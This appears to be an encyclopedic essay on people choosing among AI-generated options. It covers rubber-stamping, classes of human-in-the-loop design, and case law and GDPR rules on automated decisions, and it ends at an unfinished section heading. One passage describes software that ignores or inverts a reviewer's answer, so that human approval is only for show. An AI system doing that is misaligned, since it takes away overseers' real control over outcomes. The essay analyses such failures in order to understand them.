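# Human Choice Among AI-Generated Options: Legal Requirements, Accountability and the Risk of Rubber-Stamping

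## How a person comes to choose among options made by an AI

In human choice among AI-generated options, software drafts the possible decisions in a case and a person picks one before anything takes effect. This happens in staff discipline and dismissal, health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment, welfare claims and the selection of military targets. In many of these fields, a law or an institution's own rules reserve the final choice for a person, so that somebody will weigh the case and answer for the result. Critics reply that the person often gives the case very little thought and approves whatever the software proposes, which is known as rubber-stamping. How far they are right about a given workplace depends on who drew up the list, what the person could do besides pick from it, and what happened to the choice afterwards.

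In a hypothetical case, a worker keeps arriving late. Her firm's personnel software flags the pattern and gives her manager three options: dismiss her, give her a final warning, or take no action. Together, these are the option set. The manager is the reviewer, the person who must choose, approve or reject before a decision takes effect.

### From the question to the appeal

Someone has already framed the question by the time a manager chooses among the options. For example, a personnel officer may have decided a year earlier that five late arrivals in a month would open a disciplinary file and that the software should then propose a sanction. The officer could have had the software ask the worker for an explanation instead, but because of that earlier decision, the file is about punishment before the manager hears of it.

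The software then generates candidate responses from the material it has: clock-in records, the contract, the staff handbook and perhaps earlier cases. Suppose it drafts six, including a later shift and a meeting about childcare. A filter removes three that conflict with policy or have no letter template, and a ranking step orders the other three, say by similarity to past decisions. The manager may have no way of learning that the removed options existed, and leaving them out can steer the choice as effectively as a recommendation can.

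The interface then presents the options to the manager. It might show three cards with dismissal on top, each with a one-line reason and a button. Its designers have already decided whether the attendance log is on the same page or four clicks away, and whether one card is ticked in advance. When the manager chooses, the software records the choice with a name and a time, drafts the letter and notifies payroll. The worker may then challenge the decision through the firm's appeal procedure or before a court or tribunal. Unless someone designed the software to keep more information, the record will show that a named manager picked "dismissal" but not how six options were reduced to three.

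A provisional choice can also come before the display. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, in which the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or declines it, from a human-first workflow, in which the person must reach a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. The lateness case is AI-first. In a human-first version, the manager would read the attendance record, write down a response, and only then see the three cards.

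### In the loop and on the loop

A decision support system ranks, recommends or drafts options but does not formally decide. In practice, its output may still determine the outcome in most cases.

Two further terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the decision cannot take effect until a person acts, so no letter reaches the worker before the manager clicks. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the software would send the final warning at five o'clock unless the manager stopped it. If the manager is on holiday, the letter goes out only under the second arrangement.

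In practice, people use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and they trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, a person who must authorise a grave act; and in machine learning, a user whose corrections become training material. A company that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these. The manager in the lateness case has the authorising role.

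### What the person's answer can change

Both terms describe only what happens if the person does nothing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts arrangements by how much the person can do, using a route planner in a car as its example.

In the simplest version of a route planner, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner presents one route, which she can take or ignore. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, meaning that the person can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect the result. In another version, the planner presents several routes, with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. This is an endpoint action, a single real choice at the end. In the most interactive version, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling,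 what she needs to bring, and then whether anyone is coming along, and each answer affects the next question. It may end by suggesting a route, the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday. Chiodo and colleagues call this involved interaction.

The underlying definitions come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what procedures can compute. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the program is the software, *T*, and the oracle is the person, whose answers form a function *f*. Together they compute a result, *T^f*. The developer writes *T* without knowing *f*, so the possible runs form a tree that branches wherever the person might answer differently.

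A real query is a fork whose branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. Suppose the personnel software asks the manager whether the worker apologised, stores the answer, and proposes dismissal either way. The manager has answered a question, but no real query has taken place. The person may also answer any question with an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output, and Chiodo and colleagues do not count that halt as an outcome. The three classes follow:

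- Trivial monitoring contains no real query. The software computes the same result whoever sits in the chair, and the person can only prevent it from arriving.
- An endpoint action contains exactly one real query, and the answer to it is the output. In the theory this is a many-one reduction.
- Involved interaction contains more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. This is a Turing reduction.

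Whether a question is real depends on the whole procedure around it. Chiodo and colleagues give an arithmetical example. A machine has to guess an integer *n*, knowing only that *n* = *m* + *k* for some integers *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even, and the answer rules out no value of *n*. It then asks whether *k* is even. This second question is real, because the two answers together determine whether *n* is even. Without the first question, the second would not be real either. So a reader who inspects a form one question at a time can overrate or underrate it.

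This classification does not match the older terms. Chiodo and colleagues group trivial monitoring with human-on-the-loop arrangements, but a single proposed dismissal that waits for the manager's signature is in the loop by the definition above, because nothing happens until the manager signs. It is still trivial monitoring. A firm can truthfully report that no dismissal goes out without human approval even when the approver has no way to bring about any other result.

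### One screen, several classes

Now keep the screen constant, with three cards reading "dismissal", "final warning" and "no action", and vary only what else the manager may do.

| What the manager may do | What follows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the three cards | The firm carries out the pick | Endpoint action |
| Pick a card or write in another option, such as a later shift | The firm carries out the pick | Endpoint action, with more possible outcomes |
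| Ask for more options and give a reason, as often as necessary | The software drafts a new list in the light of the reason | Involved interaction |
| Send the case back with a new fact, such as a changed bus timetable, as often as necessary | The software reassesses the case and returns with new options | Involved interaction |
| Pick a card or cancel the case | A rule further down the line turns every pick into a dismissal | Trivial monitoring |

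Letting the manager write in an option matters most when the software proposes a single outcome, because it changes the arrangement from trivial monitoring to endpoint action. When the software already shows three cards, adding a write-in option doesn't change the class, but the software no longer sets the limits of the choice. If the firm lets the manager send a case back only once, the arrangement falls between endpoint action and involved interaction, a region that Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave aside. "Send back" may only remove the file from the queue, in which case it works as a stop button.

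The rule about stopping can put two nearly identical arrangements in different classes. If a screen shows one proposed dismissal and a "reject" button that simply ends the process, the arrangement is trivial monitoring. If a card reading "no action" replaces the button, it becomes an endpoint action, because closing the file with a finding counts as an output and halting does not. The worker keeps her job in both versions. The distinction has some merit, since a recorded finding may bind the firm later, while an aborted process leaves the matter open. But a firm could move up a class by relabelling a button, even though Chiodo and colleagues intended the real query to expose arrangements that merely look like human involvement.

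Proving which class a system belongs to is also harder than assigning it one. It is easy to show that a person is present, but showing that the person always faces a real query requires an analysis of the entire computation, not just a few sample runs. Chiodo and colleagues describe two problems that a manager would not see: software that asks people things it could work out itself, and software that collects an answer and then ignores or even inverts it.

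They favour involved interaction because a procedure that may consult a person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that consults the same person only once. Each question also reveals something about what the software is doing at that moment, so one large opaque computation becomes several smaller ones. However, they argue that involved interaction makes responsibility harder to trace.

Asking in stages is also more practical. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, is computationally close to choosing once from a list of 2^20 (over a million) options, but a person can answer twenty questions and couldn't read a list that long.

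The classes describe the power a design gives the reviewer, not how the reviewer uses it. A manager who clicks the top card after two seconds has answered a real query, just as one who spent the morning on the file has. Chiodo and colleagues accept this and add a separate list of failures, including fatigue, time pressure and deference to the machine. They also warn that a long exchange can hide shallow engagement when the reviewer gives many small answers that barely change the output.

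### How common the arrangement is

A reliable count of how often an AI proposes and a person selects is hard to find. Surveys of insurers and employers instead count how many organisations use or are considering such software for a given task. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), gives the answers of 93 American health insurers to questions that sixteen states sent in October 2024. One subject was prior authorisation, the consent that an insurer must give before it will pay for a treatment. Of the 76 companies that sell individual cover, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for the purpose of approving them, and 29 of those had a system in production. For denials, the numbers were 9 (12%) and 4.

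One insurer described a model designed to either approve a request or pass it to a person for ordinary review, never to deny it. Another wrote that its staff keep the final say over any denial, reduction or modification of a service. By these accounts, the software can approve a request on its own, but only a person can deny one. Unlike the manager in the lateness case, the reviewer receives a file because a model has already failed to approve it. These are the companies' own descriptions, from a period when many of the systems were still at the research stage. The states agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance, which may have encouraged candour.

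Figures on employment are broader and less precise. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that automates or supports managerial tasks. Across the six countries, the adoption rate was 14% for tools that sanction poor performance, which would include the lateness system, and 23% for tools that reward good performance. Average adoption of tools that evaluate workers in any way ranged from 11% in Japan to 35% in the four European countries and 90% in the United States. The OECD did not separate tools that recommend a sanction from tools that impose one, and many of the tools do not use AI. The 14% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the adoption of systems like the invented one at the time of the survey than as an estimate of it.

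These numbers depend heavily on definitions. Desmarais (2025) reported that one in four European workplaces used algorithms and AI to make decisions that affect employees' working lives. The OECD found that 79% of firms in its four European countries had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and it attributes its high rates to its broad definition. Neither figure shows whether a person chose from a list of options.

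*Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports that studies of AI-assisted decisions mostly cast the AI as a recommender, which suggests what it computes to be correct and leaves the person to respond. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025) cites a taxonomy by Gomez and colleagues, who likewise found that simple forms of interaction prevail. Chiodo and colleagues examined a 2024 catalogue by Andersen and Maalej of ten human-in-the-loop design patterns, three of which concern systems already in use. In one, the person makes the final decision based on the machine's output. In another, the person takes over cases the machine cannot handle reliably. In the third, the person accepts or corrects what the machine produced. Chiodo and colleagues classed all three as endpoint actions or trivial monitoring.

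## Why some decisions are reserved for a person

Suppose the firm in the lateness case requires a manager to approve each dismissal before it takes effect. The firm could have several reasons. The contract may give only managers the power to dismiss. The firm may want someone who can explain the dismissal and take the consequences if it was wrong, or it may believe it owes the worker a judgement by another human being. It may expect managers to catch mistakes, or it may see a conflict between values that no formula can settle. The manager's task depends on the reason, and for some of these purposes a signature is enough.

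### Legal power

Legislation often gives a decision to a named office-holder. The United Kingdom ended 2025 without a specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state (Mondaq, *AI and public law*, 2025). Courts there still rely on older rules about who may use a public power and how.

The leading case on delegation is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works requisition property, and a ministry official took a factory on their behalf. The company argued that a commissioner should have decided in person. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally. An official may therefore use a minister's power in the minister's name, while the minister remains answerable to Parliament.

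Sometimes the person named in the law must decide personally. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The power to detain applied only where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court reasoned that whether a minister must act personally depends on the structure of the legislation, its wording and the gravity of the consequences. It held that the order was invalid, and that Adams's detention and his convictions for trying to escape were therefore unlawful (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2020). In 2023 Parliament passed provisions designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively. Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal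 of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* reports that critics thought the court had departed from the settled understanding of *Carltona*.

Software fits badly into this scheme because *Carltona* concerns officials for whom a minister is accountable. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, argues that the doctrine cannot handle the problems that arise when AI makes decisions in a minister's name. A legislature can avoid this difficulty by authorising the software directly, as Australia did in its Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decision can count as the agency's own.

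An official who has the power to decide must also actually use it. Under the rule against fettering discretion, an official may follow a general policy but must remain willing to hear reasons for departing from it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, which ruled out the company's gas cylinders. The House of Lords accepted the policy because officials had been prepared to listen to anyone with something new to say. By the same reasoning, a welfare officer who always accepts the software's top-ranked option has in effect adopted a policy, and a court could ask whether anything the claimant said would have changed the result, which may be hard to answer. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of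 England and Wales, has warned that it can be difficult to tell which considerations influenced an AI system's output.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which he asked the tax office to waive. An officer keyed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter accepted a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid, but the tax office later said that it had never waived the rest. The court ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority agreed that the letter, naturally read, settled the whole debt, but held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process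 of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest.

Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that an officer with authority had sent what looked like a decision, and that officials should not be able to disown such a letter because they had meant something else. He compared it to a letter that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong and the official signs without reading. He also doubted the majority's prediction that such cases would be rare, since agencies increasingly automate all or part of a decision. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal on the ground that it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

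Here the requirement of a human mind protected the tax office from being held to its own letter, although people usually defend it as a protection for the citizen. The requirement is also easy to meet. The majority asked whether the officer had reached a conclusion about the interest, and a manager who clicks "dismissal" after two seconds has probably reached one about the worker.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, when sentencing. In a passage quoted in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), the court called the program "merely one tool" and left judges free to rely on parts of its assessment and reject others. But a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently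 support the sentence. The court also required written warnings about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its method. Even if the score was decisive, a judge can comply by writing down other reasons that would have justified the sentence, and an appeal court would struggle to detect this.

Public-law rules on delegation and fettering discretion do not generally bind a private employer. If the employer's contract requires only a manager's approval, her signature may well be enough, but if it requires her to consider the case first, her signature is only evidence that she did.

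### Answerability

A second purpose is to have someone give reasons for the decision and bear the consequences. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, observes that English public law developed around human officials who had to explain their decisions to the courts. Sales (2025) points out in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that a public body must give a court all the relevant material explaining how it reached a decision. An official who cannot interpret the software's output may be unable to do so.

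Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine has shaped a harmful outcome and no person can fairly be blamed. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary assumption that people are responsible for a machine when they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning during use, its maker and operator may be unable to do either. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail.

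In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers could not foresee the act, the commander did not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons would be wrong. One reply is that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. This reply works well when the commander was reckless, but less well when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still did something nobody intended.

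Having a person choose before the outcome seems to close the gap, since someone has then made the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that it may be fair to hold her responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, she may merely absorb the blame. Elish and Hwang use the term "liability sponge" for this danger.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a more exact test with two conditions:

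- **Tracking:** the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** the outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

In the lateness case, suppose the worker was late because her bus route changed, and the firm accepts this as an excuse. Tracking fails if the software does not account for the route change and the manager has no time to ask about it. Tracing fails if the manager does not know how the software works and the person who configured it never thought about dismissals. The manager's name on the dismissal letter changes neither result, though it does give the firm somebody to blame.

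The tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement, so it can be met without a person approving each case. A well-designed system that changes its output when the facts change might meet it better than one with an inattentive approver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account therefore supports human control more clearly than human approval of every decision.

### Respect for the person affected

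An accurate and well-explained decision can still seem wrong if nobody listened to the person it concerns. Sales cites *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), in which Lord Reed explained that people see themselves as responsible agents, and that fair procedure respects this by letting them take part in decisions that affect them.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, human involvement is valuable in itself, because a machine decision treats someone as an object, reduced to what Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow". In the weaker version, it is valuable because of what the human decision-maker does, such as hearing about individual circumstances or letting the worker dispute how she has been described. One reason to be suspicious of the strong version is that a signature might satisfy it, and it is hard to see how the worker is better respected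 because a manager who never spoke to her pressed a button.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to become more accurate, so they look for a defence of human judgement that does not depend on people being more accurate. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be exposed to judgement, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places. Software cannot change places with a defendant because it has no liberty to lose. A human judge decides knowing that the same law could be applied to her, and punishment becomes something that citizens do to one another as equals.

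In the lateness case, this requirement means that the manager must also be bound by the attendance rules and have that in mind when she chooses. A manager with no fixed hours would meet it poorly, however carefully she read the file. The same objection applies to courts, since many judges are very unlikely ever to face the charges they try. The requirement is easy to meet but rather weak if the same law need only formally cover the judge. If judges need a realistic prospect of being in the defendant's place, it also counts against a good deal of existing human judgement.

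Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which a legal decision seemed less legitimate to people the more AI contributed to it. However, their judgment depended far more on whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had aggregated it.

### Error correction

The most familiar reason for human review is that software makes mistakes. Crootof and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correction, and all three could arise in the lateness case. The clock may have recorded the wrong time. The times may be right, but the worker may have been late because her manager had sent her to another site, so the general rule doesn't fit. Or the software may repeat a pattern the firm ought to reject, because it learned from years in which the firm punished part-time staff more harshly.

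To correct any of these, the manager needs information that the software lacked or misread and the power to change the result, and her signature adds nothing without them. She can also make decisions worse by overriding good recommendations, or by adjusting so many cases that workers with the same record receive different sanctions. How well reviewers do has to be measured, and it can change as software improves. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit of unemployment-fraud accusations in Michigan found that 93% were wrong when software acted alone and 44% were wrong even when a person had reviewed them.

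### Choices with no common scale

Some cases are difficult even when all the facts are known and nobody has made a mistake. The manager may care both about fairness to the colleagues who cover for the late worker and about the worker's duty to a sick parent. She may think that neither option, giving a final warning or taking no action, is better than the other, but also that they are not equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable and the choice between them a hard choice.

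*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the small improvement test to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose the manager thinks a final warning delivered in person is slightly better than one sent by letter. If the letter and no action were equally good, the in-person warning would have to be better than no action. If she still has no preference between the in-person warning and no action, then the letter and no action were not equally good.

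Software that pursues several objectives usually handles them in one of two ways. One is to give each objective a weight and add up the scores. Suppose the personnel software scores each option from 0 to 10 on fairness to colleagues and on kindness to the worker:

| Option | Fairness to colleagues | Kindness to the worker | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
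| Dismissal | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Final warning | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| No action | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

A small change in the weights moves dismissal to the top. The software produces a definite ranking with either set of weights, because a single total can only show two options as equal or one as better than the other. The alternative is Pareto optimisation, which removes an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here it removes nothing, and it would leave the same list whether the manager found the choice easy, found it hard or was indifferent between the options.

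Wang concludes that current AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. Wang treats large language models separately because they can discuss several objectives and call a choice hard. But a model asked to compare two holiday destinations is not choosing between them. In Wang's view, an agent that could identify a hard choice would still face the problem of resolving it. People can sometimes form a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. Current agents can pick arbitrarily, but they lack the autonomy to revise their objectives in this way, and Wang considers the trade-offs of giving them that autonomy unclear.

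A minority of philosophers think a choice is hard only because we don't know which option is better. If they are right, more information could in principle settle hard choices, and there is less reason to reserve them for people. If Wang is right, it is still unclear at which stage a person should choose. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, each with a different balance between total deaths, regional equity and transport distance. They identified the rules for which no alternative did better on one measure without doing worse on another, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once a rule is chosen, it ranks every patient automatically. Similarly, whoever set the weights in the personnel software made much of the value judgement before any manager saw the cards. A manager who signs off the top card adopts those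 weights, perhaps without knowing what they are.

### The case for a machine decision

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that there is no general justification for a right to have a person decide. The justifications he considers and finds insufficient are population-wide accuracy, the subject's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are too poorly reasoned or not individual enough, and harm to others. He argues that an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better, and could also address most concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

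This is a serious challenge because the alternative to software is an official who may be tired, inconsistent or prejudiced. Sales acknowledges that automated systems can apply rules uniformly across more cases than any official could compare, and can avoid decisions made on a whim. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) criticises EU technology law for assuming "human exceptionalism", which may protect bad practices merely because people carry them out.

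One difficulty with Huq's right is that "well-calibrated" would have to mean more than it does in statistics, where a forecast is calibrated if events given a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. Suppose 200 of a firm's 1,000 workers will be late again next month. Software that gives every worker a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't use it to predict who will be late. The right would therefore have to require software that can tell cases apart. There also has to be an outcome to check the forecast against. The firm can find out whether a worker was late again, but no later event will show whether she deserved dismissal. Huq allows for limits of this kind, since he thinks the proper boundaries of machine decision-making come from the technical limits of prediction.

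Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is a more direct reply, because it would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. Crootof and colleagues take no collective position on whether people or machines should decide, but they similarly say that dignity and the need for justification might be reasons to prefer a human judge in sentencing, even if software predicted reoffending better. Where a statute names an officer to make a decision, greater accuracy doesn't give software the legal power to make it, although it may give the legislature a reason to change the statute.

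Huq's objection seems strongest against rules meant only to reduce errors. If software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a reviewer, requiring a reviewer adds errors. The objection is weaker where the worker wants someone to hear her out and answer for the result, but that takes much more than putting a person at the end of the process. A firm that rejects Huq's argument in the name of dignity and then gives each manager ten seconds per case loses the benefits of both the machine and the human decision.

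### Rules that leave the role open

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a lawmaker might want a person in the loop to play. Four of them, the corrective, justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles, correspond to purposes discussed above. The other five have less to do with the quality of the decision:

| Role | What it would mean in the lateness case | Would a signature be enough? |
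|---|---|---|
| Resilience | The manager takes over or stops the process if the software fails | No, she must be able to notice the failure and act |
| Stand-in | Her presence shows that the firm has done something about the risks of automation | Yes |
| Friction | Her involvement slows dismissals down | Partly, since even a signature takes some time |
| "Warm body" | The firm preserves a manager's job | Yes |
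| Interface | She enters the facts or tells the worker the result | No, but she need not decide anything |

One person can play several of these roles at once, and the roles can conflict. Someone who slows a process down may make it less efficient on purpose. Professionals may also defend their jobs by saying they catch errors, which discourages lawmakers from considering better software instead.

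Lawmakers rarely say which role they want the person to play. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which required human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Protecting health and safety suggests that the person should correct errors, while protecting fundamental rights also involves dignity, and these aims may require different people with different powers. Crootof and colleagues see a wider pattern in which lawmakers notice something that software does badly and add a person to compensate, without asking how the person and the software will work together.

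They recommend that lawmakers state the person's role, or at least require those who design or use a system to state it. A company that gives a well-supported account of the role could face lighter scrutiny, and one that refuses could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in court. The firm's rule about dismissals would be better if it also stated the manager's role. If she is there to correct errors, she needs the attendance log and the power to choose a different outcome. If she is there only to explain the decision to the worker, she needs to understand why the software put dismissal first, but she doesn't need the power to change the decision.

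## Rules that apply unless a person is really involved

Data protection law usually restricts decisions that software makes alone. It seldom requires a person to decide, whereas the EU AI Act directly requires human oversight of some systems. If the lateness software dismisses the worker without anyone looking at her file, the firm needs a legal ground for automating the dismissal and must give her information and a way to challenge it. If the manager decides, ordinary data protection rules still apply, but the firm avoids most of these additional duties. The firm's obligations therefore depend heavily on what counts as the manager deciding.

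### Article 22 and the official guidelines

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The leading judgment on it is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The CJEU, the Court of Justice of the European Union, divided the article into three conditions, all of which must hold:

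1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's reliability or performance at work.
3. It has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree.

Dismissal meets the third condition because it ends a contract. A final warning is less certain to meet it, though it may determine whether the worker is dismissed the next time she is late.

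The CJEU read the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Oddly, a worker whom software lawfully dismisses can insist that a human look at her case, while Article 22 gives no such right to a worker whose manager really did decide, because the article does not cover her case.

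The EU's data protection authorities explain what "solely" automated means in guidelines last revised in February 2018. According to a passage that Zwenne (2022) quotes, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the software's recommendation and considers other factors in making the final decision. The reviewer's role must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also warn firms against fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automated profiles without influencing the result.

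"Other factors" sets a fairly demanding standard. A manager who reads the one-line reason on the top card and agrees with it may be right, but she has considered only what the software gave her, and it is hard to say what she added.

### What a firm gains by adding a reviewer

A firm that stays outside Article 22 avoids its prohibition and can also avoid a duty to explain its decisions. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that this covers only the solely automated decisions described in Article 22. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) argues that the GDPR's text also allows a broader reading. The Austrian data protection authority adopted a broader reading in 2020, when it upheld a request for information about a decision that was not fully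 automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian view because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation. The AI Act later added a separate right to an explanation for some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

The firm may be tempted to rush these reviews because doing so saves so much time. Suppose it has 2,000 lateness files a year. If a manager spends thirty seconds on each, the reviews take about 17 hours, compared with 1,000 hours at thirty minutes each. Either way, every file has a manager's name on it, and if nobody checks how the reviews were done, the firm stays outside the restrictions. Thirty-second reviews are not legally sufficient, but a regulator or the worker has to discover that the reviews were that short.

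The rule also turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. A manager may check the dates, ignore the reasons and change one case in fifty, but the law still has to treat each decision as either really involving a person or not. A firm may therefore get no legal benefit from improving its reviews from very poor to mediocre, and it gets none from improving reviews that already barely qualify.

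### When the score is already the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to sign a contract. The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

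The CJEU held that a credit score could itself be a "decision" if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The word was broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers with an insufficient score a loan in almost all cases, so the score already affected the applicant significantly.

The remaining argument was that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring under the special rules for automated decisions, while the bank might have that duty but would generally lack the information. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on the company that can fulfil it. This interpretation did not ban credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions.

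An advocate general, who gives the CJEU an independent opinion before it rules, had reached a similar conclusion. He reasoned that the score tends to predetermine the lender's answer, so the lender's own step is purely formal (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

The Court examined the score, which a machine had produced, and considered the bank's behaviour only in deciding how much the score affected the applicant. It did not ask whether the bank's staff were involved enough to stop the refusal from being solely automated. A score could therefore count as a decision even if the bank's loan officers had full authority and good training, provided that in practice they nearly always refused people with low scores.

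### What that could mean for a shortlist

The CJEU did not rule on lists of options, so applying SCHUFA to them is an inference. In recruitment, for example, software might read 200 applications and show a recruiter ten, rejecting the other 190 applicants before anyone has read their applications. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of the decisions Article 22 covers, so the article would probably protect those 190 even without SCHUFA. SCHUFA becomes relevant to the remaining ten if the recruiter almost always picks whoever is at the top.

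In the lateness case, the software leaves out possible outcomes instead of people. It could make the decision by ranking dismissal first, which might lead managers to dismiss, or by filtering out the later shift, which might prevent them from choosing it. The ranking is closer to the SCHUFA case. If dismissal came first in 100 files and managers dismissed the worker in 97, a court might see the same pattern as with low credit scores.

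However, managers' agreement with the ranking does not show that it influenced them. The ranking may have changed very little if managers dismissed 96 of 100 comparable workers before the firm bought the software, but it probably changed a lot if they used to dismiss 40. The CJEU did not have to make this comparison because it relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a factual finding made the score a decision. A firm whose managers regularly choose something other than the top-ranked option would have a good answer to a claim based on SCHUFA, if it had kept figures showing this.

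The missing later shift is a harder case. If the manager cannot write in another option, the software has ruled out a later shift for this worker, whatever the manager thinks. But nobody refused her one, and she may not know that it was ever an option. She would have to persuade a court that removing it was a decision about her and that it made a significant difference, perhaps by showing that managers had often chosen a later shift when they could.

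Who runs the software also matters. The gap that troubled the CJEU arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. A firm that builds its own ranking can explain it and is clearly accountable for the dismissal, so there is less need to treat the ranking itself as the decision. An outside supplier that sends a ranking to many employers and keeps the weights secret looks much more like SCHUFA.

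A list may also lead only to an investigation. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch government system that identified people worth investigating for possible fraud. Biber reports that the court accepted that a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person concerned. However, the court ruled against the system under the European Convention on Human Rights and gave no opinion on whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR. If the lateness software only opened a disciplinary file, the Hague judgment would not settle whether opening the file was a decision.

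### Uber's reviewers

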